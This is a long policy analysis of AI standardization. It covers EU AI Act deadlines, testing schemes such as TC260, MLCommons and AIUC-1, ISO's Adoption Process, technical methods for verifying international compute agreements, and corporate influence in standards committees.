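The missing standards also led to a change in the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, says compliance had become more burdensome than legislators expected, partly because standards were delayed and partly because national authorities and assessment arrangements were set up late. The regulation dates from 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, less than a week before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

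| High-risk systems | Original start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As Legal 500 emphasises, the rules will apply on these dates whether or not the standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another extension.

If another standard took as long as EN 18286 to get from enquiry to citation, its enquiry would have to start by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by the first deadline. Providers would then get the legal benefit only on the day they had to comply, leaving them no time to adapt. Skipping the final vote could save some months. For AI in regulated products, the enquiry could start as late as 19 August 2027, which allows much more time.

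The extra time may not change the drafting much. In December 2025, when the amendment was still a proposal, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) predicted that it would not significantly affect JTC 21's work. The postponement mainly gives companies time to use whatever JTC 21 produces.

The high-risk rules also generally exempt systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that released its screening program in November 2027 and didn't change it could avoid the rules. Many AI products change too often to benefit for long, but the exemption gives their developers a reason to describe each change as minor.

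### When the Commission can write the rules itself

If harmonised standards don't arrive, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are technical rules it writes into EU law itself. Article 41 of the Act sets two main conditions. First, the standards bodies have refused the Commission's request, missed its deadline, or produced standards that don't follow the request or don't adequately protect fundamental rights. Second, the Commission has not cited a standard for the requirement in question and doesn't expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

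For accuracy and robustness, CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline and no standard has been cited, so whether the Commission can act depends mostly on what counts as "a reasonable period". It could fairly decide to wait while drafts are in progress, but waiting would be harder to defend if they were still unfinished in late 2027. For quality management, the Commission can no longer act this way because EN 18286 has been cited.

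Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the common specifications, or the parts that overlap.

The Commission could use this power to make an ISO test method part of EU law and add the pass mark that ISO had left out. It wouldn't need a large committee to agree on every sentence, but it would need a test that works. Its officials' experience so far is in reviewing other people's drafts, and they would have the same immature methods to choose from as JTC 21.

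## Which other bodies write AI testing standards, and can their work enter ISO?

The European Commission or an ISO committee could base an AI test on material that government institutes, engineering associations, industry groups and certification companies have already published. Some of this material is general advice, and some includes test questions and pass marks. Since October 2026, ISO and IEC have had a new procedure for adopting texts published by other organisations.

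### American guidance and tests

NIST is a government agency, so it approves its own guidance after public comment, and companies don't have to follow that guidance. Its AI centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order directs US agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". "SI" in new American documents therefore means ordinary AI.

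The centre's draft guide to automated benchmarks, from January 2026, covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. A second draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), followed in November and is open for comment until February 2027. Uplift is the help an AI system gives people beyond what they already know.

CAISSI also developed a test, DualChem, with the data company Scale AI. It has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tried it on about 30 models, which were generally right about half the time. The best scored about 67%, with a margin of error of roughly four points given the number of questions. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

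DualChem would be hard to standardize. A high score means a model could help a poisoner as well as a chemist, so it's unclear what the pass mark would be. Its developers also keep the questions secret so that models can't train on them, but anyone could buy an ISO standard that contained them.

NIST's programme for testing models on hidden data is no closer to the refusal test. Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. Other countries can hardly vote for its method while it is unpublished, and it still was in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

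NIST wants its work to reach standards bodies. In its "zero drafts" project, it picks a topic, publishes a concept paper, writes a draft, revises it after public comment and submits it as a proposal. A draft on documenting models and datasets was ready for comment in July 2026. NIST expects committees to change whatever it submits.

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) listed testing methods and metrics among the topics that were urgent and ready for standardization, though it said some subtopics needed more study. It put test datasets and conformity assessment in a second group that needed more scientific work. Its caution about datasets still looks right, but it looks premature to have called testing methods ready, since NIST's own draft on testing was still only an outline two years later.

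American evaluators also contribute to the international network of government institutes that ran the joint testing exercises. The network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore but not China, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A committee could borrow advice on running benchmarks from the network's first guide to good practice, NAAIMES (2026). The guide doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results, so the committee would have to find the test and the pass mark elsewhere.

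### Tests with numbers in them

China has the closest official counterpart to the refusal test. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, a provider tests its service on a sample of at least 300 questions it should refuse and another of at least 300 it should answer. The service must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Companies use these requirements in the safety assessments that Chinese regulators expect before a public launch.

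The second rule fixes a weakness in the hypothetical refusal test, which a chatbot could pass by refusing everything. An ISO committee should copy this rule. The test is weaker statistically, because a service with a true refusal rate of 94% would still pass a 300-question test about 28% of the time. Providers also compile their own question banks, so two scores of 96% may not be comparable.

A bigger obstacle is that the Chinese list of risks includes political content, such as incitement to subvert state power, and many countries would not accept refusing such content as a safety requirement. ISO and IEC allow an International Standard to contain options where markets have legitimate differences, if it presents them as equally valid. A committee could therefore standardize the sampling and the two-sided scoring, and let each country decide which requests the service must refuse.

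Singapore's government began AI Verify as a voluntary testing framework with software tools, and the AI Verify Foundation now develops it with companies. In May 2025 the government published a draft starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Companies can run many of the tests with the foundation's free software. Singapore also sponsors ISO/IEC 42119-8, so some of this experience may reach ISO through that standard.

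MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, has probably come closest to a finished test for chatbots. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, had 24,000 prompts, half of them hidden from developers, across 12 categories of hazard. A chatbot earned the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its replies were unsafe, which allowed at most 11 failures on the 12,000 hidden prompts. Lower grades depended on how the chatbot compared with reference models. But the first version tested only single replies, so it is little help in testing agents or chatbots that users coax into giving harmful instructions over many messages.

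### IEEE, ETSI and ITU

These three organisations have long experience of writing standards, but they have published less that a laboratory could use to test a chatbot.

IEEE 7001 (2021) defines levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators, and an assessor can check whether a system meets them. The levels don't measure safety, so a robot that injured someone could still reach a high level if it recorded exactly how the injury happened. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, announced a European Standard on AI security, EN 304 223, in January 2026. Developers who follow it are expected to test their systems, but it doesn't include a set of attacks to test them with. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes Recommendations on many aspects of AI. One from 2020, F.748.11, covers benchmarks for the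 chips that run neural networks. These benchmarks measure the chip's performance, not the safety of the model running on it.

### Schemes that companies can be certified against

In 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, launched STAR for AI, whose controls focus on cybersecurity. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company released AIUC-1 the same year. AIUC-1 is mainly for AI agents in business.

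Trout and colleagues compare the two with ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk management framework. Trout and two colleagues disclose that they work for the company that owns AIUC-1. Their comparison is still useful because readers can check much of it against the texts.

The standards and frameworks differ in how they address made-up answers, such as a refund policy that an agent invents. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to have some verification procedure. NIST's framework lists made-up answers as a risk and recommends safeguards. STAR for AI has a general control on checking outputs but none specifically for this problem. AIUC-1 prescribes technical safeguards, such as filters that compare answers with their sources, and a company gets the certificate only if its agent passes an outside evaluation. STAR for AI also requires reliability testing, but only AIUC-1 sets minimum scores.

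| Source | Who approves the text | Does it contain tests? | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISSI | The agency | Mostly guidance, with a few benchmarks | Evaluators and US agencies |
| TC260 | Chinese standards authorities | Yes, with pass marks | Providers of public AI services in China |
| AI Verify | Singapore's government and the foundation | Yes, as software | Companies that volunteer |
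| IEEE | A balloting group, then IEEE's standards board | Mostly criteria and processes | Engineers and assessors |
| ETSI | Its members, and national bodies for European Standards | Security requirements | Developers and operators |
| ITU | Governments and other members | Some, mainly technical benchmarks | Telecoms and technology companies |
| MLCommons | Its members | Yes, with grades | Model developers |
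| STAR for AI | The Cloud Security Alliance | Testing required, no scores set | Cloud and AI suppliers |
| AIUC-1 | One company | Yes, with required scores | Sellers of AI agents, and insurers |

### Proposals from countries and liaison organisations

NIST has to submit proposals to SC 42 through ANSI, the American member, just as Singapore's authorities went through their own national body. This is the simplest route for most outsiders, because they need to persuade only one national body to get a proposal onto the ballot. The proposal then goes through the ordinary ISO stages.

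An international organisation can instead apply to become a liaison. The ISO/IEC rules set out three categories of liaison, and two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve each application.

| | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Not-for-profit bodies with members worldwide or across a broad region | Intergovernmental organisations | Not-for-profit bodies with relevant expertise |
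| Where it takes part | Committee and working groups | Committee, as an observer | One working group |
| Can it propose a standard? | Yes | No | No |
| Can its experts lead a project? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it vote on drafts? | No | No | No |

Applicants in categories A and C also need a process for consulting stakeholders and reaching consensus. The central office consults the national body of the country where the applicant has its headquarters. If that body objects, the technical management board decides.

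A category A liaison cannot vote, but the committee must treat its comments like those of a country, and its experts can run the working group that writes the text. MLCommons and the Cloud Security Alliance, both not-for-profit membership organisations, look like plausible candidates. The company behind AIUC-1 is not eligible for any of the three liaison categories. Becoming a liaison doesn't save time, because a liaison's proposals go through the same drafting and ballots as everyone else's.

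### The Adoption Process

The faster route, the Adoption Process, is for texts that already exist. On 5 October 2026 it replaced the ISO and IEC fast track and JTC 1's own procedure for turning publicly available specifications into International Standards. According to ISO, it is meant to fill gaps in a committee's programme without repeating others' work.

The committee's secretariat, any P-member or a category A liaison can propose a published document from any source if its publisher agrees. An outside organisation can also apply to become a Recognized Submitter and then submit its own documents. That status lasts two years at first, and the submitter loses it if it doesn't submit a document within six months, or a year with an extension.

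| Step | Who must approve | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the submitter, if it uses that route | Two-thirds of the P-members voting | 8 weeks |
| Starting the adoption | Two-thirds of the P-members voting | 4 weeks |
| Enquiry vote on the text | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | 12 weeks |
| Publication | Central office | Up to 6 weeks |

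That adds up to 22 weeks for a document a country proposes, or 30 for one from a new Recognized Submitter, plus time for paperwork between steps. An ordinary project that used every permitted week would take about 200 weeks.

However, nobody can edit the text during adoption. If the draft passes but the comments show that it needs immediate changes, the adoption ends. The document can then enter the ordinary process only if the proposer allowed for this when submitting it. One serious mistake in the scoring formula could therefore lose the proposer most of the time saved. Showing the text to national bodies before publishing it would help proposers avoid this.

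An adopted text must also follow the neutrality principle, so it can't require an outside assessor. This is a problem for the two most detailed private tests. AIUC-1 requires an outside evaluation, so its owner would probably have to publish an edition without that requirement first. MLCommons could submit its procedure, but a developer can't check its own chatbot against prompts that MLCommons keeps hidden. The standard would have to describe how to build a suitable set of prompts, which is harder than supplying one.

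Revisions are slow too. The original publisher can stay responsible for maintaining the text, but each revision it proposes has to go through the whole adoption process again. AIUC-1 changes every quarter, so by the time ISO published one edition, at least one newer edition would be out.

### What happened to Office Open XML

The old fast track is best known for a dispute over Microsoft's file format for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Ecma International, an industry standards body, approved the format as ECMA-376 in December 2006 and submitted it to JTC 1. The text was about 6,000 pages long, and countries had five months to vote on it.

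The ballot closed on 2 September 2007. Of the 32 P-members whose votes counted, 17 (53%) were in favour, well short of two-thirds. Of all 69 votes, 18 (26%) were negative, just over the limit of a quarter.

Opponents argued that five months was too short for a text of that length and that an ISO standard for office documents, OpenDocument, had already existed since 2006. They also objected to settings that required software to behave like an old version of Word without explaining how that version behaved, and to the format keeping a spreadsheet error that treats 1900 as a leap year. The voting drew complaints too, and Sweden's national body annulled its own vote because one participant had voted more than once.

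Countries sent in about 3,500 comments, many of them duplicates. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to settle them. They could discuss only a small share individually and dealt with most of the rest in a single vote. Countries then had a month to change their votes, and enough did for the standard to pass, with 24 of 32 P-members in favour and only 10 of 71 votes negative. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success, and ISO and IEC published the standard, ISO/IEC 29500, in November 2008.

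The fast track took nearly two years and damaged ISO's reputation among many software developers. Under the present rules, a text with 53% support would probably fail the four-week ballot, before any vote on its contents. If it passed that ballot but failed the enquiry vote, the adoption would end, with no meeting to rewrite the text and win back votes. The lack of a meeting spares small national bodies from reviewing thousands of pages of changes in a hurry. It also means that the Adoption Process suits short, uncontroversial documents, and few AI safety tests are likely to be both short and uncontroversial.

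Some adoptions have gone much more smoothly. IEEE published IEEE 7000, a process for addressing ethical concerns in system design, in September 2021, and an ISO/IEC/IEEE edition followed in November 2022. But companies have less reason to fight over a design process than over a test that their products might fail.

### What ISO's name adds

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. When a government does so for a purpose such as safety, it is harder for other countries to argue that the regulation is an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country would therefore have some protection against that argument if it wrote an ISO refusal test into law, but might have to defend its choice if it used AIUC-1 instead.

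Standards from bodies other than ISO and IEC can also have this status. The agreement doesn't list which bodies count, but WTO members have agreed on six principles for deciding, including openness, transparency and consensus. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected a standard from a group that new countries could join only by invitation. ITU should pass that test easily and IEEE has an arguable case, but a standard controlled by one company would almost certainly fail.

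The advantage may be smaller for AI than for lifts or toasters, because the agreement covers goods and it is unclear how far it applies to a chatbot offered as an online service.

ISO's name may not help much in an American court either. Trout and colleagues expect judges to use NIST's risk management framework instead of ISO/IEC 42001 when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. They note that in cybersecurity, American courts rarely refer to ISO 27001 and prefer NIST's framework, apparently because it is free and comes from a US government body. A developer that sells only in the United States might therefore get more legal benefit from following NIST's framework.

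### If a private standard gets there first

Private standards can become very influential without ISO, and a private test can become a legal requirement within three years. Underwriters Laboratories introduced a standard for a device that detects dangerous electrical arcs in 1996, and the US National Electrical Code required such devices from 1999. Trout and colleagues report that American home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Other things also changed over those 23 years, so we can't credit the device with the whole decline.

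Something similar could happen with AI agents. If insurers offered better terms to companies with an AIUC-1 certificate, and large customers began to ask for it, most sellers would get one regardless of what SC 42 did. When a project is likely to finish so late that the market adopts another solution, ISO/IEC rules require the committee to cancel it or turn it into a different kind of document.

For a buyer who wants to know whether this year's refund agent works, a good private test that changes every quarter is probably better than a three-year-old ISO test. But the buyer has to trust the test's owner. A company that earns more when more firms seek certification has a reason to keep the pass mark low enough for firms to reach, and it can change the rules without asking anyone. Insurers who pay for accidents caused by certified agents would push for a higher pass mark, but only for harms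 that their policies cover.

Foreign regulators have less reason to accept such an arrangement. China and the European Commission seem unlikely to rely on a test that an American company can rewrite every three months. Rival private tests could also leave a developer paying for several certificates for the same risk. An ISO document would be most useful if it set the testing procedure and left out the prompts. AIUC-1 or a Chinese national standard could then refer to it, and their owners could keep updating the prompts without another ISO vote.

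## Could methods for verifying international AI agreements be standardized?

Verifying an international agreement on AI means checking governments, whose intelligence services may help them hide violations. Inspectors need to know what a government's chips have been used for, while the government wants to reveal as little as possible about its models.

The United States and China have nothing like an agreement to tell each other before training any model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (VOA, 2026) reports that in September their officials discussed a way to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but that it was not yet working in mid-November. The two presidents then agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how that will work,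 according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### From declaration to inspection

Each country would first declare its chips and what they were used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the owners and users of large clusters declare their hardware, models, data and code, using technology that lets inspectors test the sensitive parts without copying them.

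Suppose one country declares a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training. Over 90 days:

time available = 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours

time needed for a secret run = 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = 69 million chip-hours

A secret run would take 32% of the chips' time, so inspectors don't have to account for every hour. If they can confirm that declared work filled 80% of the time, the remaining 20% is too little for a violation, even if the country makes its chips run 50% faster. Researchers call this method compute accounting.

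Hardware attestation is one way to confirm the declared work. When a chip starts, built-in code calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software it will run. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number and the fingerprint with a private key stored inside it. The random number prevents an old reply from being reused. The inspector then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprint against a list of approved programs. Approved software could then keep a signed log of everything the chip does.

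The time a chip takes to reply could also show roughly where it is. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,000 km away. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that this depends on protecting the chip's private key. An owner who extracted the key could have another computer answer from the right place while the chip worked somewhere else.

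Partial re-running relies less on the operator's own chips. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and code used in between. Inspectors pick some of the segments between copies at random, re-run them in a data centre both sides trust, and compare the results. If 50 of 1,000 segments are false, re-running 60 gives a 96% chance of picking at least one false segment. If only five are false, the chance is 27%. Small rounding differences between computers prevent the results from matching exactly, so inspectors need a tolerance. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might invent records of work it never did that still pass this check.

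Inspectors could attach their own devices to find work that is missing from the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out of a data centre. The operator must later show that its declared work matches those fingerprints. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the same idea to the electric current that chips draw.

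Physical inspection is much simpler. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could also restrict the cables. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group and a slow link to the outside, which is enough for answering users' questions in text but too slow for joining a large training run. For rented chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of cloud companies' logs and bills. The companies would probably have to share information, because a customer could split a forbidden job among several of them.

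### How ready the methods are

| Method | Readiness, according to its proponents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Governments must let inspectors in |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable with little preparation | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Hardware attestation | Limited versions exist | Current chips are probably not secure against a state |
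| Partial re-running | Needs a trusted data centre and better tests for faked records | Operators may fake the records |
| Network and power sensors | Needs research, manufacturing and installation | Results are imprecise |

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress.

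Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI weapons, one of the hardest subjects to check, to remain limited even then. The two presidents have found common ground on this subject.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that estimates for security mechanisms built into chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. A state's attempt to defeat a full-scale system might narrow that range, but no state has tried yet.

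All these methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposed agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and argue that enforcement will fail first at hidden data centres. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site would need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Public sources have linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to an owner, leaving about 4.5 million less well accounted for.

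Verification also gets harder as algorithms improve. If developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, the hidden site needs only 29 days, and the secret run in the declared data centre takes about 3% of the chips' time instead of 32%. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think that robust auditing could limit errors in companies' compute reports to about 6%. If a country could hide 6% of its chip-hours, inspectors would still notice the run that takes 32% but could miss the one that takes 3%.

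### Security certificates that already exist

Some of the hardware would fit into certification schemes that are decades old. The best known is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), which covers the security of computing products. The maker of the gateway device could apply for a certificate today.

The device's maker would first write a "security target", which states what the certificate will cover, which threats the device must resist, and the conditions it is assumed to operate in. The maker could base this on a protection profile, a set of requirements for a whole class of products. Nobody appears to have published a profile for devices that monitor AI agreements, so a group of governments would probably have to write one.

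A licensed laboratory then studies the design, repeats some of the maker's tests and tries to break in. The seven assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, and a higher level means a more thorough examination, not necessarily more security features. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. The process commonly takes six months to two years, and the certificate covers one version of the product. A company that releases a new AI chip every year could spend most of each chip's time on the market waiting for a certificate.

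The assumptions are a bigger problem for treaties. Many protection profiles assume that the product is in a locked room and that its administrators are honest, but in a treaty inspection the administrators work for the party being inspected. Smart card evaluations are a better model because they account for an attacker who has the card and plenty of laboratory equipment.

About 30 countries, including the United States, accept one another's Common Criteria certificates, at least for the less demanding evaluations. China has adopted the same criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, as a national standard, but it isn't part of this arrangement, and it and the United States don't accept each other's certificates.

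ISO/IEC 19790 covers cryptographic modules, such as the part of a chip that stores its signing key. Of its four levels, level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence, and level 3 requires the module to erase its secret keys if someone opens the cover. Level 4 adds protection against intrusion from any direction and against extreme temperatures and voltages. The United States and Canada run a joint programme based on the standard, in which the government review alone has often taken more than a year. A certificate shows that the module guards its keys well, but the module will still sign a false log if the rest of the chip supplies one.

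Certified hardware also fails. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break Intel's security-certified Trusted Platform Module, a component that stores keys and supports attestation. The same research, published in 2020, showed that keys could be extracted from an STMicroelectronics module certified to Common Criteria level EAL4+ by measuring how long the module took to sign messages. ISO and IEC had published the specification for such modules as ISO/IEC 11889. For agreements between states, a security certificate is a sensible minimum, but inspectors would be unwise to rely on it alone.

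### Open specifications for attestation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical specifications, has already specified how attestation messages should pass between parties. Its RFC 9334 distinguishes the device that produces evidence, the verifier that checks it and the party that relies on the result. RFC 9711 defines a format for the signed claims.

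TRACE, an open specification for recording what AI agents do, builds on both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes a signed record that links the software an agent ran, the policies that applied and the tools it used. OPAQUE, the company that developed TRACE, has another specification that ties a model's weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration of this second specification uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

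ETSI's TS 104 033 sets security requirements for the computing platforms that host AI, including support for protected logs and secure boot, which checks that nobody has altered the system's software (summarized in Help Net Security, *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, 2026). A treaty could reuse parts of it, but such requirements mainly protect a data centre's owner from intruders and customers from one another, while treaty inspectors need protection from the owner.

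These formats also don't specify whose signature to trust. China would have to believe that an American manufacturer hadn't given its government a copy of the signing keys, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

### What ISO could settle, and what it couldn't

| Part of the system | ISO could standardize | The parties must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Units and file formats | Which chips and sites to declare |
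| Attestation | Messages and security tests | Whose keys and software to trust |
| Re-running | Sampling and numerical tolerances | Where to do it, and what inspectors may see |
| Inspection | Competence of inspectors and laboratories | How many visits, where and at what notice |
| Results | How to report uncertainty | How much doubt to accept, and what follows a violation |

The choice of units matters. Nvidia's headline speed for the H100, for example, is about twice its ordinary speed, because it applies only when the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. Two countries that used different figures could get estimates of a training run's compute that differed by a factor of two, and so disagree about whether the run had crossed the threshold.

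The Chemical Weapons Convention already splits the work this way. Laboratories that analyse inspection samples must be accredited, normally to ISO/IEC 17025, and do well in regular proficiency tests. The convention determines when inspectors may take samples and what happens if they find a nerve agent.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts a dispute over nuclear tests that no technical committee could have settled. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the number each government proposed depended on how much doubt it would accept. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

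Some methods also need an institution to run them. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rates detailed hardware inventories as currently hard to introduce because no central body has the power to demand them. An ISO format for the inventories would be easier to write, but it wouldn't give any body that power.

Publishing a standard could also help a government that plans to cheat by showing it how the checks work. Openness lets outside experts find flaws, but Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details confidential. For example, the standard could include the sampling rules, while inspectors kept secret which segments they had chosen until the operator had handed over its records.

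### No formal proposal yet

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have formally proposed an ISO or IEC standard for verifying international AI agreements. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) reviewed existing security standards to prepare for future minimum requirements, but it is a research project with no standing at ISO. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* discusses safety mechanisms built into chips and says it isn't yet clear which rules they should enforce.

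Two governments in a hurry could write the technical rules into an annex to their agreement instead of going through ISO, where other countries would have to vote. There are signs that experts could draft such an annex together. For example, Chinese and Western researchers jointly wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. An ISO standard would be more useful if many countries joined the agreement, or if chip makers wanted one design they could sell everywhere.

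A standard for company records could come first, because it doesn't depend on a treaty. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants AI companies to report regularly how they use their computing power and outside auditors to check the reports. Dean and Larsen suggest logging each job's chip type, chip-hours, user, model and data. ISO could standardize that log, and bodies accredited to ISO/IEC 17029 could confirm the totals. The categories of computing use would be harder to agree on, since a company under pressure to slow down would have a reason to label its work on more capable models as safety research.

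## Who decides what goes into a standard?

National standards bodies vote on ISO standards, but experts write them, and most of those experts work for companies or other organizations. For example, Britain's national body could vote for or against a refusal test for chatbots. Before the vote, a small group of experts would have decided what counts as a refusal, and some of them might work for companies that sell chatbots.

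### How a company gets a say

National bodies form their positions in "mirror committees", groups of local experts that follow the work of an international or European committee. Companies, universities and charities can join, often for a fee. A company with offices in seven countries can join seven mirror committees, so it can have a say in seven national votes even though each country has only one.

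Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes how JTC 21, the committee that drafts standards for the EU's AI Act, decides what goes into them. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and several of its interviewees were anonymous, but their accounts agree. One interviewee heard people from seven countries voice very similar opinions in a meeting, then realised they all had the same line manager.

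Companies also gain influence by writing drafts. Drafting often starts with a blank page and an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal testing policy can offer it as the starting point. A national committee may list dozens of members, but an officer of one such committee estimated that about 20 follow the work and at most five write the standards.

National votes still limit what the drafters can do. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21, but a head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on. A company that wants a weak test therefore has to persuade the other committee members or outlast them. Outlasting them may be easier, since attending meetings is part of its employees' jobs.

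### Who takes part

ISO counted 31 participating members and 16 observers in SC 42 in December 2020, and the committee has probably grown since. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, has 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts, according to its *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026).

An expert's country does not always show who employs the expert. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists SC 42's chair, Wael Diab, under the American national body, while the Observatory reported in January 2025 that he was a vice president of Huawei's research arm. The convenors, who lead the working groups and judge when a group has reached consensus, came from 11 countries in November 2024, of which only China and South Africa were not rich. Both convenors of the joint group on AI testing were British.

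The most recent count of ISO participants by employer that the Observatory could find was from 2004, when industry and consultants made up half. The Observatory did its own count for JTC 21 and identified 143 people.

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

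Nearly a quarter of the company employees worked for American firms, including four each at Microsoft and IBM. All four employees of Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

The Observatory found most of these people through LinkedIn. The European Commission put the total at more than 200, so the Observatory's count leaves out over a quarter of them. The Observatory sees no reason to expect bias, but consultants have a more obvious motive than civil servants to advertise their committee work.

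The European Commission reports that in JTC 21's own questionnaire, from March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This may not conflict with the Observatory's result, because company employees are only 38% of the Observatory's sample if consultants count as independents. Whether industry dominates JTC 21 therefore depends heavily on who the consultants' clients are, and consultants don't have to disclose them.

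The balance in the mirror committees is clearer. Britain's AI committee had 89 members, more than half from industry and two from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the committee's 52 members came from industry.

### Do the companies need to be there?

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that technical specifications require technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This argument is a good one when the standard covers a verification method, because a developer's engineers know how their filters work and which tests a model is likely to recognise. A committee without them could easily write a test that is useless in practice.

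But the argument for including companies doesn't justify letting a few of them supply most of the drafters, or concealing whom anyone works for. Some people in industry are unhappy too. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) list unequal participation and influence in the committees among the problems facing AI providers, and warn that the standards could keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI association.

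### Unions, consumers and poorer countries

EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standards work. They can take part in JTC 21 but can't vote. Their EU grants average €1.65 million a year for the small business group, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for the environment and €366,000 for the trade unions. That money has to cover their work on standards for every subject, from toys to cement.

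The help has had some effect. The small business group leads the working group responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the consumer organisation has experts in every JTC 21 working group. But one non-profit participant told the Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents.

At the international level, outside organisations can take part as liaisons. SC 42 had 19 category A liaisons in November 2024, and ISO now lists 26, including Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. MLCommons and the Cloud Security Alliance also have category A status, so either could already propose an AI test itself. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has the more limited category C status.

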